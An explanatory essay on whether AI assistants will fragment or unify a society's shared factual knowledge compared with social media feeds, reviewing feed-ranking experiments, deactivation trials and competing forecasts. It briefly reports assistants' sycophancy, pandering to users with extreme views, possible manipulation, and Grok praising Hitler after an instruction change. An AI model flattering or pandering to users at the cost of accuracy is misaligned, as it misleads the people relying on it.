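# How AI assistants and generated content may affect shared factual knowledge, compared with social media

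## What shared factual knowledge is, and how assistants now supply it

Collective epistemics refers to how a society forms, checks and spreads beliefs, and how well those processes track the truth. It includes schools, newspapers, courts, laboratories and gossip, as well as social media feeds, in which a platform's algorithm ranks other people's posts for each user. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it has also included AI assistants, which are language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, that answer users' questions in conversation. Critics have long blamed feeds for weakening the stock of shared facts that a society uses to make collective decisions. Researchers now disagree about whether assistants will weaken that stock further or restore part of it.

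The question matters because people can check so little for themselves. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from an old point in philosophy, that nobody has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others, such as scientists and journalists. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe or that a drug works has almost never tested either. What a population believes therefore depends a good deal on the channels through which testimony reaches it.

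### Agreement and accuracy

Complaints about a lost "shared reality" tend to run together how far people agree and how accurate they are. Each can change without the other, which gives four possible situations:

- People agree and are right. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer.
- People agree and are wrong. For much of the twentieth century patients and doctors alike put stomach ulcers down to stress and spicy food, when a bacterium caused most of them.
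- People disagree and one side is right. Some parents think the measles vaccine causes autism and others think it does not. It does not.
- People disagree and everyone is wrong. Two neighbours argue over whether foreign aid takes a quarter of the US federal budget or a tenth. For decades it has taken around one percent.

Here, shared factual knowledge means factual beliefs that are both widely held and true, as in the smoking example. A society can lack it because people disagree or because they agree on a falsehood, and the two cause different kinds of harm. A society split over vaccines has trouble acting on the right answer, even though some people already know it. If a society instead agrees on the wrong theory of ulcers, it readily treats the wrong thing and has little reason to look again. Two Australian doctors who rejected the consensus on ulcers eventually overturned it, so a move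 away from agreement is not always a loss.

For beliefs about quantities, a little algebra makes the separation exact. Suppose $n$ people estimate a number whose true value is $T$. Person $i$ guesses $x_i$, and the average guess is $\bar{x}$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 = (\bar{x} - T)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

In words, the average person's squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the spread of guesses around that average. The spread measures disagreement and contains no reference to the truth. (Its square root is the standard deviation, the unit in which experiments on belief change usually report their effects.)

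Suppose the unemployment rate is 4%, and half the public says 3% while the other half says 5%. The group's average is exactly right, and the spread and the average squared error are both 1. If everyone who said 3% switches to 5%, the disagreement disappears, but the average squared error is still 1 because everyone is still wrong by one point. Before the switch, a committee that averaged its members' views would have reached the true figure, because their mistakes cancelled out. Averaging no longer helps once every member makes the same mistake. This is a correlated error, which is the same mistake made by many people, or many models, because they rely on the same source.

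Convergence, the movement of different people's factual beliefs towards each other, is good only if it also brings them closer to the truth. Divergence, their movement apart, should be judged by the same standard. Both differ from polarisation, which refers to how far apart political groups are in their opinions (attitude polarisation) or how much they dislike each other (affective polarisation). For example, supporters of two parties can accept the same unemployment figure and still strongly dislike each other.

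### How a feed chooses a post

A platform has far more posts than any user will ever see, so it has to select. Platforms differ in detail and keep changing their recipes, but the usual course is roughly this. The system gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts appealed to similar users. A model then estimates, for each post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it or hide it. The platform gives each of those actions a weight and adds up the results:

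$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,p(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,p(\text{reply}) + w_{\text{share}}\,p(\text{share}) + \dots$$

If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post that the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to would score 0.2. A post with a 5% chance of each would score 0.55 and rank higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Other rules remove banned material, stop one author from filling the screen, and insert advertisements. Whatever the user then does becomes training data for future predictions.

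The ranking formula doesn't measure whether a post is true unless the platform adds a term for it, such as a penalty for posts that fact-checkers have rated false. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026), an essay that leans towards assistants, describes social media as rewarding engagement rather than accuracy. That seems a fair description of the formula. It doesn't mean that false posts usually win, since people also like and share accurate ones, and experiments are needed to determine how ranking affects beliefs.

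Two people who open the same social media app at the same moment may not see a single post in common, so they may receive different facts. They follow different accounts, so the app chooses from a different set of posts for each of them. It also scores the same post differently for each person because they have clicked on different things in the past.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant composes a new text for each question, and the content of that text comes from several places.

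An assistant's factual knowledge comes first from its training text. A developer has a model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers it consists of) to make the actual next word more probable. To predict sentences about Paris well, the parameters must carry some information about Paris. Marchal and colleagues call such information parametric knowledge, and the model can later use it to answer questions. The model usually reproduces a fact correctly if it appears in thousands of training documents, but often fails to if it appears in only two. Events after the end of the training data are missing from this knowledge.

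A model at this stage can continue text but does not yet reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, in a process called post-training. They give the model sample answers to imitate, and they ask human raters which of two answers is better. They then train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly. Developers also write rules, for instance on honesty or on how to treat contested political questions, and train the model to follow them, often using another model to judge its answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

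Post-training also strongly influences which claims an assistant states flatly and which it hedges. It can introduce faults such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes answers less accurate. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, which includes being honest and serving users' real interests. Much of this research concerns post-training and tests of whether its effects persist when people use the systems.

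Many assistants can also search the web. The model writes a query, retrieves some pages and composes an answer from them, often with links. Search engines now show generated answers too, so a person can receive a model's answer to a factual question without opening an assistant. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Google's chief executive described AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search, as one seamless experience.

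The last element is the context, which is everything the model is given when it answers. This includes the user's exact wording, the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the product and, in many products, a memory of earlier conversations. Adapting answers to what the system knows or infers about a user is called personalisation. Marchal and colleagues describe the memory of current models as limited, but they expect later systems to recall a user's history and preferences over long periods, perhaps years, and to anticipate needs before the user voices them.

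So where can two users of assistants part ways? If they use the same version of the same model, they share its parameters, and with them the training text, the ratings and the rules. Differences come in around that common core:

- They may use different assistants, or a free and a paid version of the same one.
- They may word the question differently. "Is this medicine safe?" and "Why is this medicine dangerous?" invite different selections from the same knowledge.
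- The model may search for one user and not for the other. If a minister resigned last week, one gets the successor's name and the other the old minister's.
- Memory may hold different things about them, such as their profession, their country or their politics.
- Chance plays a part, because the model draws each word from a range of probable ones. The same question asked twice can produce different wording and, now and then, a different fact.

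A social media feed starts from different material for each user, and overlap arises when many people follow or like the same things, whereas an assistant starts from the same parameters for everyone and its answers vary with the context. A mistake in those parameters can therefore reach a very large number of people in much the same form, and so can a correction. Researchers would need to measure how far the shared parameters outweigh personal context in practice.

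A social media feed shows people posts they didn't request, whereas a chatbot, as Kotran puts it, "answers what you ask", so users partly choose what information they get. Someone who has never doubted a false belief has no reason to ask about it, and may keep believing it even though an assistant would have contradicted it.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compiles the available figures for other assistants, along with outside estimates.

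| Assistant | Company's own count | Sensor Tower estimate, May 2026 (monthly) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | over 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | none given |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | none given |
| Claude | none published | 245 million |

These numbers are hard to compare. A monthly count includes anyone who opened the product even once that month, so it is higher than a weekly count of the same audience. Google's own figure for Gemini in May was 900 million, well above the May estimate from Sensor Tower, a firm that applies one method to every app. OpenAI's total may also include some people more than once. A footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, says the count treats separate accounts, and separate browsers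 without a login, as separate users (cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Nobody outside the company knows how many people are counted more than once. Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Surveys avoid the double counting and can also show what people use chatbots for. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report published in June. They found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In the summer of 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question, 33% had ever used one. The most common use was searching for information, reported by 42% of all adults, or 86% of users. A fifth of adults ask chatbots for medical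 advice, and 13% get news from them.

An even larger share, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so more Americans see generated answers there than in a chatbot. But Pew asked whether people *ever* do these things, so someone who has asked one question counts the same as someone who asks about everything. The figures show how many people assistants reach, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of a person's beliefs come from them.

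The other half of the country does not use chatbots, including roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over. Among non-users, 45% cite distrust of the information's accuracy as a major reason. Among users, 58% think chatbots make them better informed, while 10% think chatbots make them less informed. But these are users' own opinions, and someone whom an assistant had confidently misled would presumably also feel better informed.

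Far more people get news from social media than from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which averages surveys from 48 markets, found that 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, for the first time more than used television (52%) or news organisations' own websites and apps (51%). Only 10% used AI chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, though the figure was 16% among people under 35. Weekly use of chatbots for news doubled in South Korea and Greece but did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. According to the Reuters Institute, Google also mostly does not show AI Overviews for searches about hard news.

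In the United States, about three times as many adults look things up with a chatbot as get news from one. If assistants are changing what Americans believe, much of the change may be about medicines, money, history and household repairs, which surveys of political knowledge seldom cover.

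## What social media did to agreement about facts

Any comparison of assistants with social media depends on what social media did, and researchers agree on this much less than public debate suggests. Critics usually argue that anyone can publish, platforms promote posts that provoke reactions, users sort themselves into like-minded groups, and each group then sees different claims about the world. The evidence is good for some of these steps and limited for others.

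### The alleged mechanism

Most people once needed an editor or producer to reach a mass audience. Social media platforms let anyone with a phone post, including people who run automated accounts, and usually nobody checks a claim before it appears.

X, formerly Twitter, also provides direct evidence on ranking, because it offers both a chronological feed of followed accounts and an algorithmic feed that adds strangers' posts and reorders everything. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm showed posts by news organisations 58% less often and posts by political activists 27% more often, so users who rely on it for facts see less reporting and more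 campaigning. It is less clear that hostility increases engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

Users follow people like themselves, and ranking algorithms can add to this by showing them more of what they clicked on before. Critics call the result an echo chamber or, when they blame the algorithm, a filter bubble (Eli Pariser's term, from a 2011 book). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, and 14.7% from ones that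 leaned the other way. Only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. Most feeds therefore favored the user's own side, but few excluded other sources. Political posts made up just 6.9% of the median feed, and news 6.7%. The researchers also classified sources rather than posts, so a conservative friend's fishing photographs count as conservative content.

The idea that each group therefore sees different *claims* has the weakest support. Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation supplied 0.76% of what participants saw when Nyhan and colleagues left their feeds unchanged. Two groups can still form different pictures from true stories, if one hears mainly about crimes by immigrants and the other mainly about crimes against them. But people don't believe everything they see, so we need experiments to find out how much a feed changes their beliefs.

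### Effects on factual knowledge

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of academics and its own researchers alter the feeds of consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the six papers the project produced.

An experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ranked all content from politically like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 Facebook users for three months. Such content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what those users saw. Most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources, and content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Belief in false claims did not measurably change. The researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on this and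 their other main outcomes. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Users saw more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the ranking algorithm was responsible for it. Political knowledge stayed the same over three months.

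Another experiment removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to the science news portal Scimex, this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut the share of political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news.

For *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues recruited 2,246 French Facebook users before the 2022 presidential election and offered a random half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts for several weeks. Participants then judged twelve headlines, six real and six invented. People who had simply left Facebook scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on political news than those who stayed. They recognised fewer of the true stories but were no more or less likely to believe the false ones. Pooling this result with earlier deactivation studies gave a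 loss of 0.09 standard deviations in political knowledge, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that Facebook informs people who never go looking for news, because their friends post about it. People who left Facebook did not replace that news from other sources, and reported spending less time on political news. The study may underestimate the effect of quitting completely, because only a little over a third of those assigned to leave said midway through that they had not looked at their feed at all.

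The largest deactivation study, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott et al., 2024), drew on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested that it reduced knowledge of general news and may also have reduced belief in misinformation. If so, people were learning both news and falsehoods from Facebook, and a single knowledge score would not show either effect.

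The effect of social media also depends on which accounts people follow. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany. For two weeks, some followed two reliable news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp, while others followed accounts unrelated to news. The news followers ended up better informed and with more accurate beliefs.

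Non-experimental evidence is mixed. Van Aelst et al. (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions*, surveyed people in eighteen Western countries and found that those who got news from social media typically had less political knowledge and more false beliefs. This is a correlation, and these people may have been less interested in politics to begin with. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, partly addressed this problem by following the same Americans over time and logging their use of apps and websites. They had tracking data for 624 people around the 2020 election and 1,010 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they picked true and false claims from stories that were doing well on social media, then asked participants to judge whether the claims were true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,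 people averaged around 0.75, and tracked time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram made no significant difference.

That is good evidence against a large, general effect of time spent on these platforms, but weaker evidence about particular kinds of use. Li and colleagues note that a small number of people consume a disproportionate share of the false information online. A platform could mislead those people badly without shifting the average much.

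### Effects on opinions and on dislike of opponents

The Meta experiments found no measurable effect on political opinions or affective polarisation either. Deactivation studies have had mixed results on polarisation, with a pooled effect of about zero. Arceneaux and colleagues describe a 2018 American study in which leaving Facebook for a month reduced polarisation, and a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who left became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The Bosnian study took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who stayed on Facebook may have seen expressions of remorse from other ethnic groups, while those who left talked mostly to members of their own.

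Experiments on X have found more of an effect. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of attitudes to policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

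According to the researchers, this happened because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept arriving after the algorithm was gone. This could also explain the null results at Meta, where users had spent years with the ranked feed before it was removed. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from other people. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may still differ in unmeasured ways. The main result also rests on only about 1,200 people, because most users were on the algorithmic feed from the start.

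In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 American users install a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for traits such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved the worst ones down for some users or added more such posts for others. After a week, people who saw less of this material rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. They ran the final survey the day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

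| Source | Change | Factual knowledge | Opinions | Dislike of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content, 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed, 3 months | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Scimex | No reshared posts, 3 months | Less news knowledge | No significant change | No significant change |
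| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook, 6 weeks | No overall change; less news knowledge, perhaps fewer false beliefs | Near zero | Near zero |
| Arceneaux and colleagues, pooled | No Facebook | 0.09 SD lower | Not pooled | About zero |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on, 7 weeks | Not measured | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Less or more hostile content on X, 1 week | Not measured | Not measured | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |

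The clearest effects of ranking social media posts are on opinions and hostility. Both can change while factual beliefs stay the same, and the studies that found these effects did not test factual knowledge.

### What trials on single users miss

All these experiments change the feeds or habits of individuals while everyone around them carries on as before. Felton (2026) makes this objection about teenagers in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, but it applies equally to political beliefs. Critics of social media are talking about what happened when nearly everyone joined. A woman who quits Facebook still works with people who use it, votes for politicians who campaign on it and reads journalists who find their stories there.

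A simple model shows what goes missing. Let $u_i$ be person $i$'s own use of social media and $\bar{u}$ the average use in society, and suppose that the accuracy of that person's beliefs is

$$y_i = a + b\,u_i + c\,\bar{u}$$

A trial compares people with different $u_i$ in the same society, so $\bar{u}$ is the same for all of them and the comparison measures only $b$. If everyone goes from no use to one unit of use, accuracy changes by $b + c$. The trials suggest that $b$ is small, but they don't measure $c$, which could be large and negative, or positive.

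More trials of the same kind won't settle this. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a plan for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their use for two weeks, with news knowledge as one of the outcomes. The trial would add evidence from more countries, but the participants' neighbours would still be online.

### Partisan clusters on a simulated platform

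Researchers can change an entire platform if its users are artificial. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. Each user had a persona, with traits such as age, income, religion and party, based on a respondent to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each user's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

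The users soon split along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index. If $E$ is the number of follows that cross party lines and $I$ the number that stay within a party, then

$$\text{E–I index} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

The index runs from −1, where nobody follows an opponent, to +1, where people follow only opponents. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92 of every 100 follows stayed within a party.

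This version showed users popular posts from strangers, which is already a crude form of ranking by engagement, so it cannot show on its own that clusters form without such ranking. A second version replaced those posts with strangers' newest ones. Attention became far more equal, with the most-followed account averaging 56 followers instead of 203, but the partisan clustering did not shrink. Giving users more posts from the other party barely reduced it. The most effective of six remedies, promoting posts that scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, brought the index to −0.74, or about 87 follows in 100 within a party. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the clustering to reposts. Users discover new accounts through what their contacts repost, and if those reposts are partisan, the network grows along partisan lines.

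So partisan clusters can form without ranking by engagement, at least among simulated users like these. A language model asked to play a Republican may behave in a more consistently partisan way than actual Republicans, who also follow relatives and sports teams. Applying the same formula to the posts seen by the median Facebook user in Nyhan and colleagues' data, with neutral sources left out, gives about −0.55. That figure counts posts seen rather than accounts followed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a milder split. The simulation tracked who followed and reposted whom, but not whether anyone's factual beliefs changed.

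### Did platforms create the disagreement or reveal it?

If clusters can form without an algorithm and changing the algorithm barely moves beliefs, the algorithm may never have been the main problem. The philosopher Dan Williams argues this in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (October 2025, republished by Public Seminar). In his view, social media mostly gives a public voice to views that were already popular but that editors, broadcasters and other gatekeepers had kept out, often for good reason, rather than tricking sensible people into believing nonsense. Once those views are visible, people learn how many others share them, the views come to seem normal, and politicians learn that they can win votes with them.

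Williams accepts that ranking makes popular content worse than it would otherwise be, but thinks it is a mistake to put most of the blame on ranking. Williams offers two main pieces of evidence. The first is research by Joe Uscinski and others suggesting that conspiracy theories are no more widespread now than in the past. The second is that political elites in many Western countries are far more liberal than voters on cultural issues such as immigration and crime, so a medium without gatekeepers was bound to sound more populist than the one before it. Williams's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* likewise argues that America's trouble agreeing on basic facts runs deeper than social media.

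On this account, people agreed about facts less than they seemed to before social media, because many already held false beliefs that newspapers didn't print. If so, social media did less damage to shared factual knowledge than it appeared to, although it may have made false beliefs easier to voice and act on.

The null results from Meta fit this well. The results from X fit less well, because Gauthier and colleagues compared people on the same platform, where gatekeepers were equally absent for everyone, and the algorithm still shifted opinions. But the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were presumably more receptive to conservative messages. The history of conspiracy theories is also weaker support than it looks. A flat trend could mean that social media had no effect, or that it cancelled out a decline that rising education would otherwise have produced.

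Williams's own mechanism is also hard to test, because it involves views becoming normal across a whole society, which trials on individuals can't detect. *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, by Williams's critic arachnemag, would treat social media and the smartphone together as a new institution. On this view, a null result from one person's feed is little evidence for or against the platforms.

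### What AI would have to beat

Williams has since argued that language models could reverse much of the damage from social media, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage*. Anyone who claims instead that AI is worse than social media needs to specify the outcome, because the threshold for being worse differs from one outcome to another.

The deactivation trials suggest that, on average, using Facebook makes people slightly better informed about politics, by around 0.09 standard deviations. If a comparable trial found that using an assistant made people even slightly less informed, assistants would be doing worse than Facebook on that measure. This could happen even if every answer were accurate, because people who use assistants may scroll less and miss news they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

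Seven weeks on X's algorithm shifted opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations, and a week of extra hostile posts increased dislike of opponents by two to three degrees on a 100-degree scale. These results give a baseline for judging AI's effects, but they come from one platform during two American summers, and a feed with another owner or algorithm might have larger or smaller effects.

Nobody has measured what mass adoption of social media did to shared factual knowledge, so there is no society-wide baseline for judging AI. Comparing the feared effect of AI on a whole society with the measured effect of Facebook on individual users will make AI look worse almost regardless of the evidence. The comparison is fair only if it uses trials on individuals for both technologies, or guesses about society for both.

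## Two opposed predictions about AI assistants

Writers disagree about how AI assistants will affect people's factual beliefs. Some expect every user to end up with a private version of the facts, while others expect assistants to bring people back towards a common version.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Matthews calls a communication technology diverging if its spread makes people in a population differ more in their sense of reality, typically because they gain access to more varied perspectives and factual claims. A technology is converging if it makes the perspectives people encounter more alike. Matthews counts social media as diverging and American network television news as converging. Neither term refers to accuracy, so a converging technology can spread a shared mistake.

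### The argument for divergence

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu made the pessimistic case in late 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*. They expected companies to place a custom AI between each person and the internet. The AI would learn that person's tastes, knowledge and values and repackage information to suit them. In their example, a model writes articles and podcasts for one Ohio State college football fan, slips in advertisements that look like news, and makes up scandals about a rival team. The next Ohio State fan gets different articles and scandals, because new text costs so little to generate that nobody needs to reuse the old.

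Put generally, the argument runs:

1. An assistant's answers are private, so nobody else sees a mistake in them or can correct it.
2. A company can fit the answers to one person.
3. The answers sound authoritative, so people tend to accept them.
4. People who rely on assistants stop consulting the sources they used to share with others.
5. So people's factual beliefs drift apart, and little brings them back together.

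The worry about authority has the most theory behind it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warned that people who come to trust an assistant's competence may rely on it uncritically. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces weighing evidence. A user who gets a finished answer with no sign of doubt or conflict can feel informed without having weighed any evidence, even when the answer is correct.

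Conversations with AI assistants are not always as private as the argument assumes. On X, people reply to other people's posts by asking Grok to check claims, and anyone can read and dispute its answers. *Are you there Grok?*, published in The Argument, puts the number of these requests at thousands a day. Conversations in ordinary chatbot apps, however, are normally private.

The argument depends most on assistants tailoring their answers to individuals. If answers were private and authoritative, and people had given up their other sources, but the assistant gave everyone the same answer, beliefs would converge on that answer, right or wrong. The other premises make an assistant more influential and its mistakes harder to catch, but they lead to divergence only if different people get different facts. Marchal and colleagues describe this possibility as an "epistemic silo", in which a personalised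 agent never exposes its user to unfamiliar views. There is some evidence of such tailoring. For example, *AI Pandering*, which used simulated users, found it strongest with those who held extreme views.

Thirty researchers have since set out a broader and more cautious case. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs:

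- Persuasion and manipulation. A government or company can use a model to push a message. A model can also mislead people without anyone intending it, for instance through sycophancy.
- Cognitive offloading. People hand over mental work to the system, and their own ability to do it may decline.
- Feedback loops. People pick up ideas and phrases from models and publish text that contains them, and developers train later models on that text. Both people and models then draw on a narrower range of ideas.

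*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines one form of the second mechanism as endorsing a claim primarily because an AI system endorsed it, or keeping a belief because the system continues to affirm it. Much of this is harmless, such as taking a recommendation about which shop to visit. It matters more when a belief adopted this way changes the person's other beliefs. For example, a parent who accepts an assistant's false claim about a vaccine may then distrust the doctor who recommended the vaccine.

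Each of these mechanisms can also lead to convergence. If everyone offloads beliefs to the same model, they will agree more. On feedback loops, Yang and colleagues argue that AI already drives homogenisation and that fragmentation may follow. This is nearly the opposite of what Bergstrom and Ogbunu feared.

Without predicting decline, the paper also argues that a mechanism that could do serious harm is worth guarding against even if the harm is unlikely. Yang and colleagues think AI could improve how people form beliefs to an unprecedented degree, but that "this will not happen by default". On this point they do disagree with the optimists, who think ordinary commercial competition is already producing that improvement.

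### The argument for convergence

Matthews starts with the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. People on X argued over whether the video showed her trying to run the agent over, and some asked Grok, which answered that she was not. Many conservatives in the thread disliked this answer, although Grok comes from Elon Musk's company and has a reputation as the least progressive of the big assistants. According to Matthews, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the time gave similar answers with a few more caveats.

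That is one incident, and Matthews chose it. The general argument, which also draws on The Argument's essay and on Dan Williams's *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), goes like this:

1. A handful of companies supply most of the assistants people use.
2. These companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models give similar answers to factual questions.
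3. Customers pay for accuracy, so competition pushes those answers towards expert opinion.
4. People put their questions to assistants and accept at least some of the answers.
5. So people's factual beliefs move closer together, and closer to expert opinion.

The Argument provides most of the support for the claims about supply. Few organisations can afford the computing power that a leading model needs, and they hire from the same few thousand researchers. Newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals make up a much larger share of the training text than of the internet, and post-training teaches models to defer to mainstream experts. In 2025 Musk's company xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to undo many of the changes. The Argument takes this as a sign that it is hard to move a model away from the mainstream while keeping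 it useful. But the episode also shows that an owner can change an assistant's answers for all its users within days. A subtler change might have caused no outcry and stayed in place.

Williams gives reasons to expect that assistants' answers will be good and that people will listen to them. In Williams's account, social media moved influence from experts to the public, and language models are "technocratising", meaning that they move some of it back to experts. AI companies hope to make money by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and Williams writes that this goal "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content" (quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Companies also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if their models make dangerous false claims. According to Hvylya's summary of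 Williams's essay, assistants also have advantages over human experts: they can address one person's particular doubts for as long as that person likes, without getting tired or condescending.

The premise about paying customers is the weak point, because customers can reward accuracy only where they can detect it. A programmer soon finds out whether a piece of code works, but a voter who asks what caused the last recession may never learn that the answer was wrong, and may prefer an answer that fits their views. Optimists could reply that the programmer and the voter use the same model, so accuracy developed for the first also benefits the second. That seems right about the model's ability to answer accurately, but it is less convincing about whether the model will give the voter an unwelcome answer. Roper adds that the owners of these models have less interest in holding power to account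 than the average news company has.

Matthews and Williams both hedge their predictions. Matthews is "not totally confident", mainly because of sycophancy, which can lead a few users into delusion after they have given a model a lot of context. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative", and Hvylya reports that it rests mostly on Williams's own use of language models. Williams also expects the effect to be modest, since most people pay little attention to politics, and a government that wanted to weaken right-wing populism would probably achieve more by bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want than by any change to the media.

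### Printing presses and television networks

Much of the optimists' case rests on historical analogy. Matthews's pre-internet example of a diverging technology is the printing press, which let Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that it also let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions between them. By The Argument's figures, Western Europe produced about 2.7 million books in the fourteenth century and 12.5 million printed books between 1454 and 1500.

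But The Argument uses printing as an example of centralisation. Printing helped to make London's English the standard and drove out other varieties. It also made possible the uniform laws and tax records that modern states depend on. Both accounts can be true, since religious beliefs diverged while language and administration converged. Assistants might have mixed effects too. They could bring people closer to agreement on drug doses and tax rules, where users mostly want to know the answer, but have little effect or push people further apart on questions where users favour one side.

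The Argument also considers the objection that billions of people can use the same few models for opposite purposes, since a model will write the strongest case for almost any position. It replies that a few gatekeepers controlled printing too, yet printers still produced conflicting books, and that varied output is different from decentralised production. This is true, but it concedes that output can vary, which is what matters for shared factual knowledge. People's beliefs depend on what they read, whoever owns the machine that produced it. The Argument itself points out that religious wars followed the spread of printing.

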